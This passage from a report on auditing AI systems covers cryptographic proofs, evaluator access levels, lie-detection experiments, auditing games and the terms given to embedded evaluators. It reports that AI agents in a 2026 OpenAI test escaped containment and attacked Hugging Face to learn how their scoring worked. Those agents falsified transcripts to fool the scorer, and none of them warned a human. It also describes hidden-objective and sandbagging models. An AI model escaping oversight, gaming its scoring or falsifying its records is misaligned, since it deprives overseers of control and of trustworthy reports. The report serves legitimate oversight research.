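Only the canaries test whether the auditor is getting the same model as ordinary users. If a substitute model answers 5% of the questions differently, five canaries with an effectiveness of 0.8 have an 18% chance of revealing the substitution, and 50 have an 87% chance. But this works only for canaries whose answers the auditor obtained as an ordinary user. Godinot and colleagues also suggest having crowd workers label the canaries, but those labels, like private reference data, show only whether an answer is correct, not whether users would get it.

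Hiding the questions would have helped only partly in Japan too. With private retrieval, Meta could not have seen which keywords the regulators entered in the Ad Library. But its staff had studied what people in Japan commonly searched for, and could have predicted many of the keywords from that.

Godinot and colleagues mention a stronger alternative, in which the questions stay encrypted while the provider runs them through a model it has committed to. The auditor would then not need to share a candidate set. But with a neural network, this requires encrypted calculations for every layer and usually changes to the model, while private retrieval needs only one light calculation per question.

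### Proving which model gave the answer

Zero-knowledge proofs address the problem of substitute models more directly. They let one side prove that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, someone can prove to a colour-blind person that two balls have different colours. The colour-blind person hides the balls, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again, and the other person says whether they were swapped. Someone who could see no difference would have only about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row, so the colour-blind person is soon convinced, without ever learning which ball is which colour.

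In an audit, the provider commits to its model by publishing a fingerprint of the weights. It can then prove, without revealing the weights, that this model produced a particular answer or has a particular demographic parity gap. Unlike canaries, such a proof does not require the auditor to have another source for the answers.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents a system of this kind called ZkAudit. The provider publishes fingerprints of its training data and weights, with a proof that training on this data produced these weights. Anyone can then propose a calculation on the data or the model, and the provider returns the result with a proof that it did the calculation correctly. Anyone can check the proof afterwards in about 10 milliseconds, so the auditor does not have to be present.

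Producing the proofs is much more expensive. On an image classifier, proving one training step for a single image took up to 328 seconds. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the computing costs of several complete audits:

- It cost $108 to check the training images of a flower classifier for copyrighted material, and the same to count the demographic groups in such a dataset. The classifier had about 1,000 training images.
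- A test of whether a film recommender was suppressing a particular item cost $0.42 for a result accurate to within 5 percentage points and $10.59 for one accurate to within 1 point.
- An audit of how the recommender's suggestions would change with different training inputs cost $8,456, because the provider had to train the model twice and prove it both times.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the last figure with the $13 million that a large listed US company pays on average for its financial audit. The comparison favors ZkAudit, since their recommender was small and covered only about 3,700 films. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, and it does not protect against a provider that manipulates its training data before committing to it.

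### Auditing the answers that users received

A proof about a committed model does not by itself show that users get that model. The provider could attach a proof to every answer, but users would have to wait for it. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) puts the wait at about nine minutes per answer for an image model with 42.5 million parameters.

Their system, also called OATH, postpones the proofs. The provider first commits to its model and proves that it is fair on a test dataset. When a user later sends a question, the user and the provider both sign what they exchange, and the user's software sends the auditor a fingerprint of the question and answer. The auditor can't read the contents. If the records don't match, the signatures show whether the user or the provider lied.

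In the audit, the provider proves that the demographic parity gap across all recorded answers is within the tolerance. The auditor then picks some of the answers at random from each group. For each one, the provider has to prove that it matches the user's fingerprint and came from the committed model. If dishonest answers or altered records change the measured gap by a certain amount,

chance of detection ≥ 1 − (1 − change in the gap ÷ 2)^(answers checked in each group)

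The division by two accounts for the fact that the provider could spread the alterations over both groups. To change the gap by 0.01, it still has to falsify at least 0.5% of the answers in one group. Franzese and colleagues checked 3,800 answers in each group, which gives such a provider about five chances in a billion of escaping detection. Five canaries would catch the same amount of cheating only 2% of the time. OATH does much better because any answer a user received can serve as a canary, and the provider doesn't know which ones the auditor will pick.

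For simple models, the costs are modest. Users waited about a quarter of a second for an answer, and an audit with 7,600 checks took about 5,000 seconds on a laptop. For larger models, Franzese and colleagues estimated the time from another proof system's speed, assuming a million answers:

| Image model | Parameters | Proving every answer | OATH, user's wait | OATH, later work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
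| LeNet-5 | 62,000 | 5.9 s | 0.23 s | 0.12 s |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 333 s | 0.23 s | 6.1 s |
| ResNet-101 | 42.5 million | 535 s | 0.23 s | 9.7 s |

For the largest model, the later work takes about 112 days of computing in total, compared with 17 years for proving every answer. Newer methods are faster for some models. *FairZK* (2025) reports proving fairness for logistic regression 96 to 161 times faster than OATH's approach.

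OATH assumes that the provider, its users and the auditor do not collude, that nobody creates fake users and that users tell the truth about themselves. Franzese and colleagues argue that severe legal penalties prevent companies and regulators from colluding. But auditors in Gujarat falsified reports for the factories that paid them, even though they could lose their certificates. The user who sends a question to hiring software may be an employer, who also benefits from a good audit result. OATH also requires data on which group each person belongs to, and this data was incomplete in most of New York's bias audits.

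### What a correct proof leaves open

If a provider knows the audit questions in advance, it can prepare its model for them, and a mathematically correct proof can then reveal little about the model in ordinary use. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined nine cryptographic schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to this kind of preparation. It rated OATH as resilient because OATH judges the model on questions from real users.

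For other schemes, they recommend test data that is independent of both the model and its training data. In practice, the provider should commit to its model before it sees any of the questions, and the auditor should use new questions each time. Godinot and colleagues' protocol does not meet this condition, because the provider sees the whole candidate set before it commits to any answers. An auditor could combine the two approaches by requiring the provider to commit to its model first and then prove that this model labelled the candidates.

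Proving that the audited model is the one users get would not stop it from detecting a test. Volkswagen's cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so a proof that the software was identical would not have exposed the cheating. A language model has the same problem if it behaves better when it detects signs of an evaluation. OATH largely avoids this problem by auditing answers the model gave to real users, but it works only for systems that turn a score into a yes-or-no decision, so it can't be used to check whether a chatbot's reply was dangerous.

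Large language models are also currently too big for these proofs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the overhead as prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still treats proofs of training as prototypes. The main alternative is secure hardware, a protected area of a chip that can certify which model ran and on which questions. It is much faster, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits where nobody will rely on such trust, and checking a sample of answers for systems that handle constant requests.

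## How much access, data and computing power an auditor needs

Cryptographic proofs let an auditor check a model without seeing inside it, but they are too slow for large language models. Auditors of these models therefore tend to ask for more access to the model itself, which companies are reluctant to give.

### The dispute over access

Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and products, which they consider too little for meaningful assurance. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask every company building the most advanced models to let independent evaluators work inside the company.

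Companies object that deep access endangers trade secrets, users' privacy and security. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, because the findings could reveal trade secrets.

Some of these risks are real. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators who see the probabilities a model assigns to each word can work out parts of its design. Evaluators who work for several companies can also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Ordinary access is not safe either. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that people have used public interfaces to extract training data and copy a model's abilities.

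Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum for an audit, but Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that it is not enough. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible questions and will probably miss rare failures. For example, if a model misbehaves on one question in a million, an auditor who picks questions at random needs about 3 million of them for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Black-box auditors also can't test a model separately from the filters around it.

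Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations in which the chatbot treats conservatives and liberals alike. With access to the activations, the auditor can check whether the model represents the user's politics. If no classifier can detect them there, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander. An auditor who can train the model can also test whether further training brings back dangerous abilities that safety training suppressed.

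The auditor can do all of this without a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that runs the auditor's analysis on the company's servers, or a secure room at the company's offices. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency already work on site at nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues add that AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers, so employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to a competitor.

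### Three proposed levels

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access but does not define it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, the model's written reasoning, versions without safety training or filters | Standing instructions to the model, topics in its training data, how its safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
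| AL2 | Word probabilities, further training on the evaluator's own data | Detailed methods of the company's own tests, settings of the model's tools | At least 20 business days | Large gains in ability |
| AL3 | Activations and other internals, full access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or when release depends on the result |

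Even AL1 gives an auditor much more access than the public has, since companies do not normally release model versions without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide AL2 today with little security risk. AL3 was more experimental, and as of January 2026 they had found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model.

They also argue that one kind of access can't generally replace another. A backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off) is very hard to find from the outside, even with the full training data. But they accept that some substitution is possible. An evaluator who sees word probabilities, for instance, needs fewer questions to measure a model's performance precisely. How far such substitution can go is partly an empirical question, which Goyal and colleagues tested in November 2026.

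### Varying three resources at once

In their experiments, a neural network plays the part of the auditor. This detector receives some information about a model and has to reach a conclusion about it. Goyal and colleagues varied three things:

- **Access** began with the model's final answers and moved inward through its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between the question and the answer.
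- **Data** was the number of queries or transcripts available for each model.
- **Computing power** was the size of the detector, measured by its number of parameters.

They trained the detector 64 times for every combination, with different random starting points and different samples of data.

### Estimating a fairness gap

For the first task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data. They rewarded unequal treatment in some and penalised it in others, so the models' demographic parity gaps varied widely. They then trained the detector on 1,155 of these models and used it to estimate the gap in 253 new ones, with 4 to 100 queries to each.

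Access to the hidden layers made little difference, reducing the average error by 0.01 to 0.03. Increasing the number of queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the detector had at least 10,000 parameters. Using a larger detector reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries.

This is to be expected, because an auditor can calculate the gap from the answers alone, without a detector. If about half of the decisions are favourable, the standard error is 0.10 with 50 people in each group and about 0.02 with 1,000.

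All the classifiers in this task answered honestly, however, which an auditor can't take for granted.

### Detecting a substituted response

In the second task, the detector had to tell dishonest answers from honest ones. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a provider that sometimes reports its model's response to an input other than the one the auditor sent.

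The detector was evaluated by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A detector that saw only yes-or-no decisions scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or how many queries it had. Access to the model's raw score, which shows how close the decision was, added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains details that later layers discard, which makes a mismatch with the auditor's question easier to see. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, and a larger detector rarely helped.

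The average with full access was only about 0.7, partly because it includes detectors with very little data and partly because the simulated provider was careful. When Goyal and colleagues tried a cruder substitution, the raw score alone allowed near-perfect detection.

Each substitution reversed the model's decision, so an auditor could have detected the substitutions without access to the model's internals by comparing the responses it received with those an ordinary user gets. Access to internals would not help against a provider that runs an entirely different model for the auditor, because that model's hidden layers would match the auditor's question.

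### Detecting lies by four language models

The third task used real language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are billions of parameters). The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, an existing collection. In each one, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and the model has been told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. When told to deceive, Llama said Bishkek was a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. A reply counts as a lie only if the model otherwise gets the statement right.

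The detector saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. Goyal and colleagues then added a summary of the probabilities the model had assigned to its words, followed by up to six hidden layers. The table gives the average AUROC for the largest detector, first with 100 labelled transcripts and then with 3,000:

| Model | Reply text only | With word probabilities | With one hidden layer | With six hidden layers |
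|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.614 → 0.798 | 0.691 → 0.883 | 0.849 → 0.961 | 0.896 → 0.989 |
| Gemma | 0.791 → 0.925 | 0.788 → 0.932 | 0.930 → 0.984 | 0.937 → 0.994 |
| Llama | 0.688 → 0.877 | 0.728 → 0.915 | 0.936 → 0.984 | 0.946 → 0.989 |
| Qwen | 0.697 → 0.855 | 0.701 → 0.884 | 0.983 → 0.996 | 0.984 → 0.998 |

For most models, nearly all the benefit of access came from the hidden layer closest to the output. For Mistral, however, detection kept improving as the detector saw deeper layers. Extra data helped about three times as much when the detector couldn't see hidden layers as when it could. Making the detector 25 times larger hardly helped, adding at most 0.035.

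Even a detector with a very good score can raise many false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose one reply in 100 is a lie, and an auditor sets a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 to flag 5% of honest replies. If the detector's suspicion scores follow bell curves, then in 10,000 replies it will catch about 90 of the 100 lies but also flag 495 honest replies. In Liars' Bench, roughly half of the replies were lies.

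### Trading access for data

Goyal and colleagues present their results as level curves. Each curve joins combinations of resources that produce the same audit quality, just as a contour line on a map joins places at the same height.

For Mistral, for example, the detector scores 0.883 with the reply text, word probabilities and 3,000 labelled transcripts. If the auditor can also see one hidden layer, the detector needs only 180 transcripts to score 0.884. Access to the layer therefore replaces about 2,800 labelled transcripts. A company that refused to reveal the layer could provide those transcripts instead, and the audit would be about as good.

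The number of transcripts needed to make up for having no access to hidden layers varies by model. For Gemma, an auditor does about as well with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.932) as with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer (0.930). For Llama and Qwen, even 3,000 transcripts could not make up for the missing layer. A regulator that based its access rules on Mistral would therefore underestimate what an auditor of Qwen needs.

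### Unfamiliar lies and other limits

The detectors did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. Goyal and colleagues tested them on models that denied knowing something or gave a wrong answer when a user stated a harmful purpose, and on models that misdescribed their own character. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

More access sometimes made detection worse. When Llama and Mistral gave wrong answers to users with harmful purposes, a detector that used the text and word probabilities scored 0.57 on Llama and 0.56 on Mistral. With all six hidden layers, it scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Extra data also tended to hurt detectors that used hidden layers, probably because they overfitted to one kind of lie.

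The detectors may have partly learned to recognize the instruction to deceive rather than lying itself. They were not given that instruction, but the models were, so the models' activations may have contained traces of it. The detectors transferred best to lies about the model's own character, scoring about 0.8, but some of those models had also been told to lie. Auditors are more likely to worry about models that lie without being told to.

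The results on fairness and substituted responses come from tiny classifiers with five inputs and three hidden layers, so the effect sizes may not apply to commercial systems. The detectors also needed training examples with known answers, such as a thousand models whose true fairness gaps had been measured. A real auditor usually has one model and no known answer for it. The auditor could build similar models and train a detector on them, but Goyal and colleagues did not test whether that detector would work on a commercial product.

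The level-curve charts show the best of the 64 runs on the test data. Picking the best score inflates it, as with Meta's many private entries on LMArena, and small differences between combinations may be luck. The lie-detection figures in the table above are averages and don't have this problem. A better method might achieve more with the same resources, so a low score does not prove that an audit is impossible.

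### Anthropic's auditing game

An auditor of a language model often doesn't know what to look for, so a detector for one particular fault is of limited use. In 2025 Anthropic tested a more open-ended search. As Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it, one group trained a language model to exploit known biases in the system that scores a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then investigated the model by testing its behaviour, examining its internals and searching its training data.

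*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed had neither the weights nor the training data and could only question the model through an API.

Four teams are too few to show that auditors need access to a model's internals. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, such as less skill or bad luck, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The game also doesn't show how much the weights helped apart from the data. According to Google DeepMind's account, success relied heavily on samples of the training data, which suggests that a team with the weights alone might have struggled. Nobody can repeat the game with the same people, because they now know the answer.

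*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its early ideas, but running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Their investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model. With ordinary chat alone it found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58%. It was a black-box tool that used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue. Tools for inspecting the models' internals helped with some models but did worse than ordinary chat on those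 trained most thoroughly to hide their behaviour.

This weakens the case for giving auditors access to a model's internals but does not refute it. In one group of tests, the investigator discovered a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 8 of 16 when it could see which concepts were active inside the model. At other times the internal evidence pointed to the right answer, but the investigator did not follow it up. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools. The best black-box tool also required control over the exact text the model receives, which an ordinary chat window does not allow.

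Deeper access also failed to produce reliable results in a harder game, in which some models hid their abilities during tests. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that the auditing team correctly classified one of five models when it wasn't allowed to train them and two of five when it was. They caution that five models are too few to support statistical conclusions.

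### Which audits need internals

An auditor testing for unequal treatment should usually ask for more of the model's answers before asking for access to its internals. Some of those answers need to come from ordinary use, because inspecting a model's hidden layers does not prove that it is the model the provider's customers use. An auditor of a hiring tool, for example, would learn more from a few hundred decisions about real applicants than from the tool's weights.

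An auditor can use either independently collected data or the model's internals to detect whether the provider is altering individual answers. Internals are most useful where outsiders can't easily collect answers themselves, as with hiring software. An auditor who relies on internals also needs some assurance, such as a cryptographic commitment, that they belong to the model in use.

Auditors have the strongest case for access to a model's internals when they are looking for something that may never appear in its answers, such as a backdoor, a hidden objective or unspoken recognition that it is being tested. Even then, the auditing game suggests that information about training can matter as much as the weights, and the experiments on lies show that a detector needs examples of many kinds of deception.

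Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose of an audit. They note that these requirements also affect who should do the audit. A company may trust only a few evaluators with its internals, and working inside the company could make them less independent. Many more auditors could check for unequal treatment from outside if companies let them ask enough questions.

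## The outside investigation of OpenAI and the terms for evaluators inside laboratories

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them, and about 700 of them attacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. They broke into its systems mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

OpenAI then let three outsiders work at its offices to find out what the agents had done and why. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have since promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies more regularly, but the two companies have disagreed with experts over the terms.

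### Seven questions and two planned days

Two of the investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings and the terms of their work on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

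METR and OpenAI agreed on 29 July that the investigators would spend two days on site and answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the nature of the test contributed. In an earlier article, METR had suggested questions like the first six, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

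The agreement left out three other questions from METR's article: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said that on 26 June a model first gained administrator access to the software the agents misused, and that the last significant attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. The investigators' evidence supported the end date, but checking the start date was outside their remit. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), runs from 12 May to 19 July. The investigation's dates excluded late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent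 using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, and 19 July, when agents took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. They also could not question the model that accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either.

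METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it estimates that the investigators used about $400,000 worth in six days. OpenAI agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could redact anything else that was not already public.

### How the evidence grew

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 others. Late on the last day, they also received a full copy of the agents' main message board. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August.

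On that visit, the investigators checked whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 such messages and could trace 25%, though the true share was probably slightly higher because the search had missed some matches. The investigators' transcripts had therefore been missing most of the attack.

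OpenAI invited the investigators back again on 15 and 16 August and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time OpenAI included every agent in the test whose transcript mentioned the main message board during the incident. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and an agent that had probably written or generated another six.

This check compared two sources, like the one that exposed the missing users in Facebook's data. Both sources came from OpenAI, so the check would not have detected material that the company had removed from both. But it did show that a selection was too narrow, which OpenAI helped confirm.

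The third visit also changed the findings, because the investigators learned that some agents had falsified the record of their own actions. The agents wrongly assumed that the scoring system would read their transcripts, so they developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained such substitutions. All the substitutions METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI's summary of the incident, published the same day, does not mention the substitutions. An auditor who reads internal records therefore has to consider that the model may have altered them, even if the company has not.

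The investigators also found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began quickly joined in. They searched all the transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human and found none, though three to six briefly considered it.

Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read most of them. About 5% of the attacking agents were copies of the same model. In its reports to the investigators, Sol made errors and sometimes adopted the agents' point of view. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised malicious code as a routine diagnostic test. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but said they might not have noticed if it had.

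### Was it a good precedent?

METR thinks so. OpenAI brought the investigators in voluntarily, while its own inquiry was still under way. It gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and let them analyse the data up to ten times faster than its usual limit allowed. When the investigators reported gaps, OpenAI supplied more data, although this delayed publication and led to a more damaging account. The investigators could also publish the terms, so readers can judge the limits. They stated at the top of their report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text said so.

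OpenAI chose the dates, selected the first transcripts and agreed to a narrow set of questions. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the investigators' private report contained more than 100. It also redacted some information about how the main model was trained and used, citing intellectual property.

The excluded questions matter more than the redactions because many of them concern OpenAI's own conduct, such as why the warning signs in May did not lead to an earlier response. OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board. It also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR did not check either statement. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did but must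 rely mostly on OpenAI for information about the company's own performance.

METR also discloses in a footnote that its investigators knew their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. The investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

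Auditors in Gujarat had reason to please the factories that paid them. METR took no payment but still depended on OpenAI, because it can investigate such incidents only if companies give it access. Its findings about the agents are detailed, and many are unflattering to OpenAI. We can learn much less from the lack of direct criticism of the company, since the investigation's scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response.

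### The promises of September

Reuters reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators inside the company access similar to that of its employees, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same on 12 September. OpenAI also endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

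On 18 September, the signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter set out five minimum conditions for such work:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control. The company does not own them, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on their findings.
- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only for a limited time, to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
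- The company does not retaliate, for example with a lawsuit, and evaluators can count on continued funding after an unflattering report.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The summer investigation met only some of these conditions. METR disclosed its terms, but OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and the investigators had to wait for data they could not look up themselves.

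OpenAI published its own principles a few days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles include time for the company to fix problems before publication. A short delay makes sense if a finding would help attackers exploit a flaw. But without a deadline, a company could release a model before the public learned what the evaluators had found.

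### The dispute over publication

The terms under negotiation were less generous than the promises. Two people who described the talks to Reuters said Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at the same time. Both companies wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

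Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed only confidential details, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

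AI companies had controlled disclosure before. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, they gave METR access to their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information it could reveal. METR could not have done the work without that access, so the exchange may have been reasonable.

Limiting redactions to trade secrets is hard because the same fact can be commercially valuable and important for safety. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments. For example, the information that OpenAI redacted about the main model's training might help a competitor, but it might also help explain why the model attacked Hugging Face. The experts' letter does not resolve this problem, since it accepts intellectual property as a reason to redact.

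### The agreements of October and November

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

Anthropic had a harder time applying the last principle. In September, it had named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to an earlier news report that Stan links to, Anthropic pays Faculty, although it said when announcing the arrangement that evaluation should not work this way.

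OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines this announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, with details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
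| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |

OpenAI gives evaluators some of the resources its researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. Critics objected that this was less than Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but reached the same conclusion about access.

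He also questions Goodfire's role, which he thinks resembles contract work. He cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The refusal suggests some independence, but the possibility that a company might buy its evaluator does not fit easily with the experts' first condition.

Apollo Research's terms on redaction are stronger than those of the summer investigation. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

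Its terms on interviews are more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says that OpenAI skipped a safety check and OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo cannot publish the allegation without other evidence. It can only report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

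How much readers learn from such a refusal depends on how often OpenAI refuses. Suppose one in ten requests concerns something damaging and OpenAI refuses all of those. If it also refuses 5% of the harmless requests, about 69% of its refusals concern something damaging. If it refuses half of the harmless ones, the share falls to 18%. Evaluators could make refusals more informative by publishing how many requests they made and how many OpenAI refused.

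### What daily presence changes

A provider can prepare for an auditor's test, but an embedded evaluator can read records that the company and its models produced for other purposes. METR's investigators studied events that had ended 16 days before they reached their agreement with OpenAI, so nobody could have improved the agents' behaviour for the investigation. When they found something unexpected, they could also ask for more data, and by doing so they discovered how much was missing.

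Working inside the company also helps evaluators study models that recognise tests. Apollo plans to examine whether models have tried to undermine their developers' control while OpenAI was using them internally for real work, when there was no invented scenario to recognise.

The company can still predict where evaluators will look if it limits their access. METR's first assessment in the November pilot covers only OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. The July attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and it happened during a test that OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning did not cover. An evaluator confined to the largest training run could easily have missed it. The right to choose which project to examine at short notice may therefore matter more than the number of days on site.

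Working inside a laboratory every day makes it harder for evaluators to stay independent. They need employees to answer questions and the company to invite them back, and they may come to see problems as the company does. Some of the proposed protections for trade secrets would make this worse. If employees watch the evaluators at work, other staff may be less willing to speak openly. A ban on working at two laboratories at once would leave evaluators more dependent on one company and less able to notice that its practices are worse than a competitor's.

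Having several evaluators at the same company can partly discourage each from softening its findings, because another might contradict it. OpenAI's pilot has four, but each has a different task, so they will seldom check the same claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

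The companies also still choose their evaluators. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, while promising "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed the OpenAI incidents. Anthropic may have had good reasons for preferring one to the other. But as long as access is voluntary, a company can withdraw it from an evaluator it finds too demanding without disputing any of the evaluator's findings.

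## Illinois, California and the federal FRONTIER Act

Illinois has passed the first US law requiring the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. California has passed two laws about who may work as an AI auditor. A bill in Congress would go further than the Illinois law but override much of it. Under all of these measures, the audited company can still choose its auditor.

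### Who must have an audit in Illinois

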